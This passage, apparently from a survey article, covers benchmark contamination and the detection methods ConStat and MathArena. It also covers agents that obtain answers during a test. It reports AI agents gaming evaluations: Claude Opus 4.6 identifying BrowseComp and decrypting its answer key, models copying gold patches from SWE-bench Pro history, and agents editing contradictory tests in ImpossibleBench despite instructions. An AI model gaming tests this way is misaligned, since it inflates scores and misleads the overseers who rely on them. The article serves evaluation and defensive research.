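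GSM1K did not pass when Haimes and colleagues tested the 50 problems that were public at the time. The classifier could distinguish them from GSM8K problems slightly but significantly better than chance. People could barely tell the two sets apart, so the difference may be in details of style that don't affect difficulty.

A twin is also useful only for a limited time. Parts of Retro-Misconceptions went online in January 2024, so it works only for models whose training data ended before then. Scale AI, which made GSM1K, committed to publishing it by June 2025.

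### Predicting one score from another

It is easier to correct for a difference in difficulty than to remove it. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) corrects for it using a group of reference models. Suppose reference models that score 60% on the new questions usually score 37% on the published ones. A model that scores 60% on the new questions and 72% on the published ones then does 35 points better on the published questions than expected. Subtracting its new score from its published score would give only 12 points, because the new questions in this example are much easier.

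To find the expected score, ConStat ranks the reference models on each set. A model whose score on the new set would put it fifth from the bottom should also score about as much on the published set as the model that is fifth from the bottom there. In symbols, the expected score is

H(x) = F_pub⁻¹(F_new(x))

where x is the model's score on the new set, F_new(x) is the share of reference models that score x or less there, and F_pub⁻¹ turns that share back into a score on the published set. ConStat fits a smooth curve through these points. The estimated inflation is the actual published score minus H(x). To find out whether it could be due to chance, ConStat repeats the calculation on random resamples of both the questions and the reference models.

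The choice of new questions determines which kind of inflation the test can find. Paraphrases of the published items reveal only recall that depends on wording. New items of the same type also reveal recall that survives rewording. A different benchmark for the same skill also reveals gains that carry over to new items of the same type, as they did with the MuSR stories.

Dekoninck and colleagues tested the method on 61 models that they had trained on benchmark items or paraphrases. Using new items written by GPT-4-Turbo, it detected 98.4% of the models. The best older method detected 70.5%, even though the researchers had tuned it on clean items that a real tester wouldn't have. The estimated inflation also closely followed the true inflation, which they measured by leaving half of each benchmark out of the training. For the models trained on GSM8K that failed the paraphrase test, the estimate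 was on average 2.28 times as large with new items as with paraphrases, so rewording revealed less than half of the inflation.

Among public models, Mistral-7B-v0.1 scored 8.3 points higher on GSM8K than expected from the new items, and Llama-3-70B scored 7.6 points higher on ARC-Challenge. Phi-2 scored 39 points higher on GSM8K than expected from MathQA, another set of maths problems. This gap is weak evidence of contamination because GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, while MathQA required the letter of an option straight away, which probably hurt a small model trained to reason.

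ConStat measures inflation relative to the reference models. If they all gained 5 points from exposure, a model that also gained 5 points will appear uncontaminated. The correction is probably also less reliable for a new model that beats every reference model, because the curve has no data at that level.

### Contests held after the cutoff

Contests supply new questions every year, and their organisers already check them for originality. MathArena, a project led by researchers at ETH Zurich, tests models within hours or days of a mathematics contest, so a developer would have little time to train on the problems.

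In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) compared models' scores on AIME 2024, which had been online for a year, with their scores on AIME 2025. To account for any change in difficulty, they compared the scores of human contestants at the same rank in each year. Many models did 10 to 20 points better on the 2024 contest than the human scores would predict, and QwQ-Preview-32B did about 40 points better. The gaps were much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent contest run by students at Harvard and MIT. This supports contamination as the explanation, since the HMMT problems are less likely to have been in the training data.

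With only 30 problems in each contest, a gap of 10 to 20 points for a single model could be chance. MathArena collects four answers to each problem and calculates its intervals as if all 120 answers were independent. This understates the uncertainty when comparing contests, because a model that solves a problem once will often solve it again. The large number of models with a gap doesn't rule out chance either, since they all answered the same 60 problems. The 2025 problems may have been harder for models but not for people.

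*Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports that a model whose training data ended in July 2024 solved 58.5% of AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 and 36.7% of those from 2025. The paper attributes the drop mainly to harder problems, because the model finished its reasoning less often on the new ones and was right every time it did finish. But a model may also finish more easily when it remembers a problem, which makes difficulty hard to separate from recall. When the model didn't finish, it still answered 6.6% of the old problems correctly and none of the new ones, which the paper interprets as a sign of partial memorisation. The model left only 19 new problems unfinished, so even with a true rate of 6.6%, it would get none of them right about a quarter of the time.

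Response length can also suggest recall. In *The Price of Thinking* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model at low effort solved two AIME 2025 problems in about 10 tokens each, too few for any hidden reasoning. It used 755 and 1,627 tokens on the problems in the same positions in AIME 2026. The model may have remembered the 2025 answers, but two problems are weak evidence.

New questions can also resemble old ones. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web and found similar versions of eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and one HMMT problem. Most were easy problems that hardly affected the results. Such overlap raises the score on the unseen set and makes the gap between published and unseen questions look too small.

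MathArena has since retired its contest benchmarks because of high scores and possible contamination. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes their replacements, which include ArXivMath, a set of questions from new research papers. A model drafts the questions from the papers and a person reviews them. MathArena releases a new edition almost every month and retires it after three months. Each edition takes about $100 in model calls and a day of human work.

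They report that a model's scores on editions from before and after its release are almost always very consistent. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because training data usually ends months before a model's release, so the model may not have seen the earlier edition either. Each edition also has only about 50 questions. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 64.2% in September 2026 to 45.7% in October, while four other models lost between 1 and 7 points, but with so few questions even Kimi's drop could just about be chance.

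### Keeping questions private

If a benchmark's maker chooses the private split at random from the finished questions, the public and private parts can differ in difficulty only by chance, so none of the tests for a retro-holdout are needed. Haimes and colleagues suggest that makers regularly compare models' scores on both parts and retire the benchmark when the gap becomes significant, though they note that this is a lot of work.

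Private questions have other drawbacks. Balunovic and colleagues object that outsiders can't verify the results and that benchmark makers may give only some companies access. Good questions are also expensive. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many subjects, needed a prize fund of $500,000.

Testing a closed model on a private question means sending the question to the developer's servers, so it is no longer entirely private. The GSM1K team thought that developers typically don't train on such data, but held back some finished problems in case they did. If a later model does better on the problems that were sent than on the reserve, the sent problems have probably leaked. At most 170 problems passed the checks but were left out of GSM1K, so the reserve could reliably reveal a leak only if it raised scores by at least about 10 points.

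Researchers can also check results on private and fresh questions against each other. Across 28 models, scores on ArXivMath correlated at 0.95 with scores on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a private benchmark written by mathematicians. Contamination that raised only a few models' scores on one benchmark would have lowered this correlation, but inflation shared by all the models would not.

### Whether private benchmarks last longer

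If contamination were the main reason that scores rise, models should reach the limit of public benchmarks sooner than that of private ones. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML, looked for this difference in 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably separate the best models. Their index compares the top score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅:

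index = e^(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n )

and n is the number of questions. The index is close to 1 when the top five scores are nearly equal. It was at least 0.7, which the study counts as high saturation, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks. Public and private benchmarks showed no meaningful difference. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated, although the trend with age was not significant on its own.

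The study concludes that hiding the test questions doesn't prevent saturation, but it included only four private benchmarks. About half of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, so four chosen at random would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time. Even if all four private benchmarks had been unsaturated, the result would not have been statistically significant, so the study could hardly have detected a benefit from hiding the questions.

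The index also doesn't measure how fast scores rise or how high they are, so five models that all score 20% would make a benchmark look saturated. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, the formula uses √n where an ordinary standard error would use n. On 1,000 questions, top scores of 90% and 88% give an index of 0.94, but with n in place of √n it would be 0.13. When Akhtar and colleagues made that change, the order of the benchmarks stayed similar, but only 18.3% stayed in the same saturation category, out of five. The finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated therefore depends heavily on the use of √n.

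The study does show that contamination isn't needed to explain why top scores bunch together. Better models' scores will bunch near the maximum of any fixed test, and developers can train for a known type of question without seeing the private items. In a small example of the second effect, Dekoninck and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on almost 6,000 questions drawn from older papers, and its ArXivMath score rose by 2.8 points.

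Scores on fresh questions are better evidence that models have improved than scores on published ones. MathArena estimates that o4-mini, the best model in May 2025, would score 17.6% on its current research benchmarks, compared with 80.6% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The questions come from papers published in recent months, and the models have no internet access during the test, so memorised questions are very unlikely to explain the 63-point rise.

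## Agents that find the answers during the test

MathArena tests models without internet access, but many current models work as agents, which carry out a task in steps using tools such as web search or a command line. An agent can find a benchmark's answers while it takes the test (test-time contamination). Probability tests can't detect this, and neither can a run without tools, which can reveal only answers the model remembers. Comparing the agent's benchmark score with its score on unpublished questions reveals the inflation in the benchmark score, because the answers to the unpublished questions aren't online.

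Rewording the questions may not do much to stop an agent from finding the answers. The agent can search for a question's subject in its own words, and if it opens a page with the original question, it can recognise it as the same question.

### Medical questions with answers online

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba, on six medical benchmarks. They recorded every page it opened and had another model judge whether the page gave away the answer. On one benchmark, they compared the judge's verdicts with human ones and found that it caught 83.3% of the exposed answers and raised no false alarms.

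The agent found a page with both question and answer for 507 of 2,089 questions from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance exams. Some websites listed the answer options in a different order. This could mislead the agent at first, but it often corrected itself within a step or two, so shuffling the options may only delay an agent that can read the page.

Agents usually answered correctly after opening a page that contained both the question and its answer. On the exam benchmark MedQA, the agent was right 7.7% of the time before it opened such a page and 89.7% of the time one step later. The increase is partly an artefact, because steps where the agent had not yet given an answer counted as wrong. Pages that contained the question without its answer did not consistently help.

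The effect on the overall score was much smaller. The agent scored 87.3% on all of MedMCQA and about 85% on the questions where it found no exposed answer. If the questions with and without exposed answers are equally difficult, the leak added 2 to 3 points. Google's commercial agent, Gemini Deep Research, visited pages with the question and answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but scored 99% with web search and 97% without.

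Wang and colleagues put the largest score inflation at 4%, on medical questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That estimate seems too high. It matches the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the questions where no search result pointed to a likely source of benchmark material (20.8%). But the agent found an exposed answer for only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most 2 points to its score.

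Restricting an agent to reputable sources doesn't always stop it from finding the answers. Valyu Deep Research, which seems to draw on curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers to the 100 MedQA questions. But its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions are based on PubMed articles.

### Anthropic's BrowseComp review

In March 2026, Anthropic published a review of Claude Opus 4.6's results on the 1,266 problems of BrowseComp. In one setup, a coordinating agent divided each problem among several other agents that searched the web. In this setup, the answers to 11 problems came from benchmark material online. For two of these, the model had first identified the benchmark.

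The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* describes how this happened. After hundreds of ordinary searches failed, the model noticed that the question was oddly specific, suspected a test, identified the benchmark and obtained the protected answer key. It checked one of the two answers with a normal web search and submitted the other directly. It tried the same approach on 16 more problems and failed. In four cases, it stopped searching for the answer itself, looked only for the benchmark and never gave a usable answer.

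The rate of unintended solutions was 0.87% with several agents (11 problems) and 0.24% with one (three problems). More agents do more searching, which gives them more chances to find a leak, but the numbers are too small to be sure the difference is real. If each of the 14 cases were equally likely to occur in either setup, a split at least this uneven would happen about 6% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, Anthropic flagged nearly as many cases with one agent (nine) as with several (11).

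The corrections to the scores were small.

| Model and setup | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, one agent | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, several agents | 86.81% | 86.57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 74.72% | 74.01% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 82.62% | 82.07% |

### Solutions left in SWE-bench Pro

Programming agents can find answers without going online. In May 2026, the startup Datacurve reported that the test environments for SWE-bench Pro contained each project's full version history, including the gold patch (the reference solution).

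Datacurve had drawn 30 tasks at random and run ten model configurations three times on each. A language model then reviewed the transcripts and marked a run as "CHEATED" if the agent had passed by reading the answer. VentureBeat gives the rates from Datacurve's account:

| Model | Share of reviewed runs | Share of passes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | more than 12% | about 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | more than 12% | about 25% |
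| Gemini models | about 1% | not given |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |

With about 90 runs per model, a measured rate of 12% is compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 21%, and the real uncertainty is larger because each task appears three times. The difference from the GPT models is still too large to be due to chance. Datacurve blames the benchmark for making the behavior possible, but adds that "Claude is the family that consistently does so". Datacurve was launching a competing benchmark, so it had a commercial interest in the result, though it also published all the transcripts.

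The leak may not have inflated Anthropic's published scores. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reports finding the same leak, hiding the history and blocking access to GitHub, where the fixed code is also available. Opus 4.6 then scored 56.7% using Terminus-2, an agent program that works only through a command line, compared with the 53.4% that Anthropic had reported. This is weak evidence, because scores also depend on the agent program. For OpenAI's models, CAIS found differences of 4% to 25% between two such programs.

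Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, ran a better comparison by testing the same models with and without the leak. Its audit found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful solutions. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

The retrieved fixes account for about 55 of Opus's original 87 points, but sealing the environment lowered its score by only 14. If it still solved every task it had previously solved unaided, it also solved about three quarters of the tasks whose fixes it had looked up before. Counting every retrieved answer as a failure would therefore have greatly understated what the model could do. Some of the drop may have come from losing legitimate uses of the internet, such as reading documentation.

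Like recall, retrieval helps most on tasks that an agent can't fairly pass any other way. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Human reviewers rejected 34.1% of the tasks, including 9.4% rejected mainly because their tests were too lenient. In most of the other rejected tasks, which make up about a quarter of the benchmark, a sound solution could fail because the description is misleading or leaves out a requirement. A model that solved every task outside that quarter would score about 75%, close to Opus 4.8's result in the sealed environment. With the leak open, Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%, which is hard to reach without hidden details or some lucky guesses.

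### Blocking, reviewing and re-running

An evaluator can put the answers out of the agent's reach before the test. For programming tasks, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a setup that deletes all project history from after the original issue and allows no network access. An agent that is supposed to search the web can't be cut off from the network, so evaluators block known answer pages instead.

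The blocklist Anthropic used for Humanity's Last Exam has 27 patterns. A program lowercases each web address, removes the slashes and blocks the page if the result contains any of the patterns. Some patterns cover whole sites, such as Hugging Face and the homework site Course Hero. Others cover a single paper, a post on X or a discussion thread. Blocking a whole site also removes pages that an agent might need for legitimate research, but blocking only individual pages misses any copies the evaluator doesn't know about. An evaluator could also block any page that contains the benchmark's canary string, but copies often lack it.

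Because a blocklist is never complete, Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read every transcript and flag any where the model might have retrieved an answer from a page about the benchmark. Staff checked the flagged transcripts and marked the confirmed cases as wrong. An improved review later found three more cases, which lowered Opus 4.6's score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

Reviewers need the transcript because a retrieved solution can be hard to tell from real engineering by the final test result alone, as AI Engineer notes in its summary of a Datacurve talk. A simpler check is to count how many patches match the gold patch exactly. SWE-bench (2025) describes a submission with an extremely high match rate on 1,736 tasks, compared with 1.7% in a normal one. The benchmark's team concluded that someone had probably included the gold patches by accident. Counting exact matches would miss an agent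 that reads a fix and rewrites it.

Once a reviewer has found a leaked answer, the score can be corrected in several ways. With several agents, Opus 4.6 originally solved 1,099 of the 1,266 BrowseComp problems, 11 of them by unintended means.

| Treatment of the 11 problems | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them in | 1,099 / 1,266 | 86.81% |
| Mark them wrong | 1,088 / 1,266 | 85.94% |
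| Remove them from the test | 1,088 / 1,255 | 86.69% |
| Re-run them with the leak blocked | 1,096 / 1,266 | 86.57% |

Anthropic re-ran the 11 problems on which the model had found leaked answers, and the model solved eight of them without the leak. Marking all 11 wrong would have denied it credit for those eight. Removing them would have treated them as no harder than the rest, but an agent may be more likely to find a leak on a hard problem because it searches for longer. For the single-agent scores, Anthropic marked the flagged answers wrong, so those corrections probably lower the scores slightly too much.

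### An agent that does nothing

Before testing any model, an evaluator can run an agent that takes no action and submits an empty answer. This agent should score zero, but *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* reports that it passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

An agent can pass a test without doing anything when the correct outcome is no change. For example, if a customer demands a refund that the rules forbid, the agent should refuse and leave the booking as it was. A grader that checks only the booking would also pass an agent that never responded.

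A high baseline makes scores hard to interpret. If an agent can pass 38 of 100 tasks by doing nothing, and it also passes 30 of the other 62, it scores 68% but has completed only 48% of the tasks that required it to act. The evaluator can report the two groups separately, or fix the grader so that it also checks what the agent told the customer.

An agent that does nothing reveals only a benchmark's most obvious faults. In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent that looks for ways to pass without doing the work. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that it solved no tasks but scored 100% on six of eight popular agent benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA (questions for AI assistants with tools) and 73% on OSWorld (tasks on a computer desktop).

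These figures show how weak the grading is, but they don't estimate how much real scores are inflated. According to AI Beat (2026), the Berkeley researchers do not claim that the top-ranked models are cheating, and present the problem as a future risk. A month later, Datacurve found that some leading models were already using one kind of leak by reading solutions in the project's history, though this is much simpler than manipulating a grader. The Berkeley researchers advise benchmark makers to keep the agent separate from the grader, keep answers out of its reach, clean any text that goes to a model acting as judge, and try to break the scoring before publication.

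### Tests that contradict the task

An agent may pass an ordinary programming task by solving it or by taking a shortcut. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes this ambiguity by changing the tests to contradict the written task, so that no honest solution can pass. The agent is instructed to follow the written task if the two conflict, so the share of tasks it passes is its cheating rate, which is ideally 0%.

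In one task, the agent has to write a function that counts the whole numbers in a range that are divisible by k and have as many even digits as odd ones. Between 10 and 20, with k = 3, there are two (12 and 18), but the test has been altered to require three. An agent can pass only by editing the test or writing code that treats this case specially.

A language model made the changes in two ways. A "one-off" change alters one expected result, as in this example. A "conflicting" change keeps the original test and adds a second that requires a different result for the same input. Zhong and colleagues applied both to tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style programming problems. For SWE-bench, they ran the gold patch and an empty patch on every altered task and discarded any task that either patch passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the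 conflicting ones. They had no standard solutions for checking the LiveCodeBench changes.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. The agents could read and edit the tests, which the original benchmarks don't allow, and they had up to ten attempts with feedback. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the pass rate on the altered tasks fell to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped the agents from editing them and preserved performance on the original tasks, but it didn't stop the other ways of cheating.

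Models that monitored transcripts detected 86% to 89% of these shortcuts on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. Reviews like Datacurve's may do better, because a command that opens a project's history is probably easier to spot than a special case hidden in a large patch.

A high cheating rate doesn't show that a model's ordinary scores are inflated by the same amount. On a normal task the agent can pass honestly, and it may take a shortcut only when it can't find a solution. In these experiments, allowing several attempts raised the average cheating rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%, perhaps because agents turned to shortcuts after honest attempts failed.

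### Fault of the model or of the test

Anthropic does not consider the BrowseComp cases an alignment failure, because nobody had told the model to limit its search. The same defence applies to reading project histories, since programmers do this all the time and someone who asks an agent to fix a bug would be glad to learn that a fix already exists. VentureBeat says that whether this is cheating or resourcefulness depends on the point of view.

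People read a SWE-bench Pro score as a measure of how well a model can write a fix. The score is misleading when the model finds the fix in the repository's history, because a new bug has no fix there. An evaluator should therefore correct the score even if the model did nothing wrong.

Whether a shortcut counts against the model depends largely on its instructions. In the main ImpossibleBench experiments, the prompt told agents not to modify the tests and to stop and explain if a test was flawed. An agent that edits the tests anyway has disobeyed, and the test's faults don't excuse it. A looser prompt asked for code that followed the specification and passed all the tests. The agent couldn't do both, so a shortcut is easier to excuse.

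The wording of such instructions can greatly change how often agents cheat. On conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate was 92% with a loose prompt and 1% with the strictest one, while o3's fell from over 85% to 33%. On SWE-bench, the strict prompt lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting the agent report a faulty task and stop worked better there, cutting the rate to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, though it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

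Telling an agent not to look up answers is a poor substitute for removing them. An agent can come across a leaked answer without looking for it, and it can't then solve the problem as if it hadn't seen it. If the answers stay accessible, the score also depends on how well each model follows the instruction, so a model that obeys can rank below a less capable one that looks them up.
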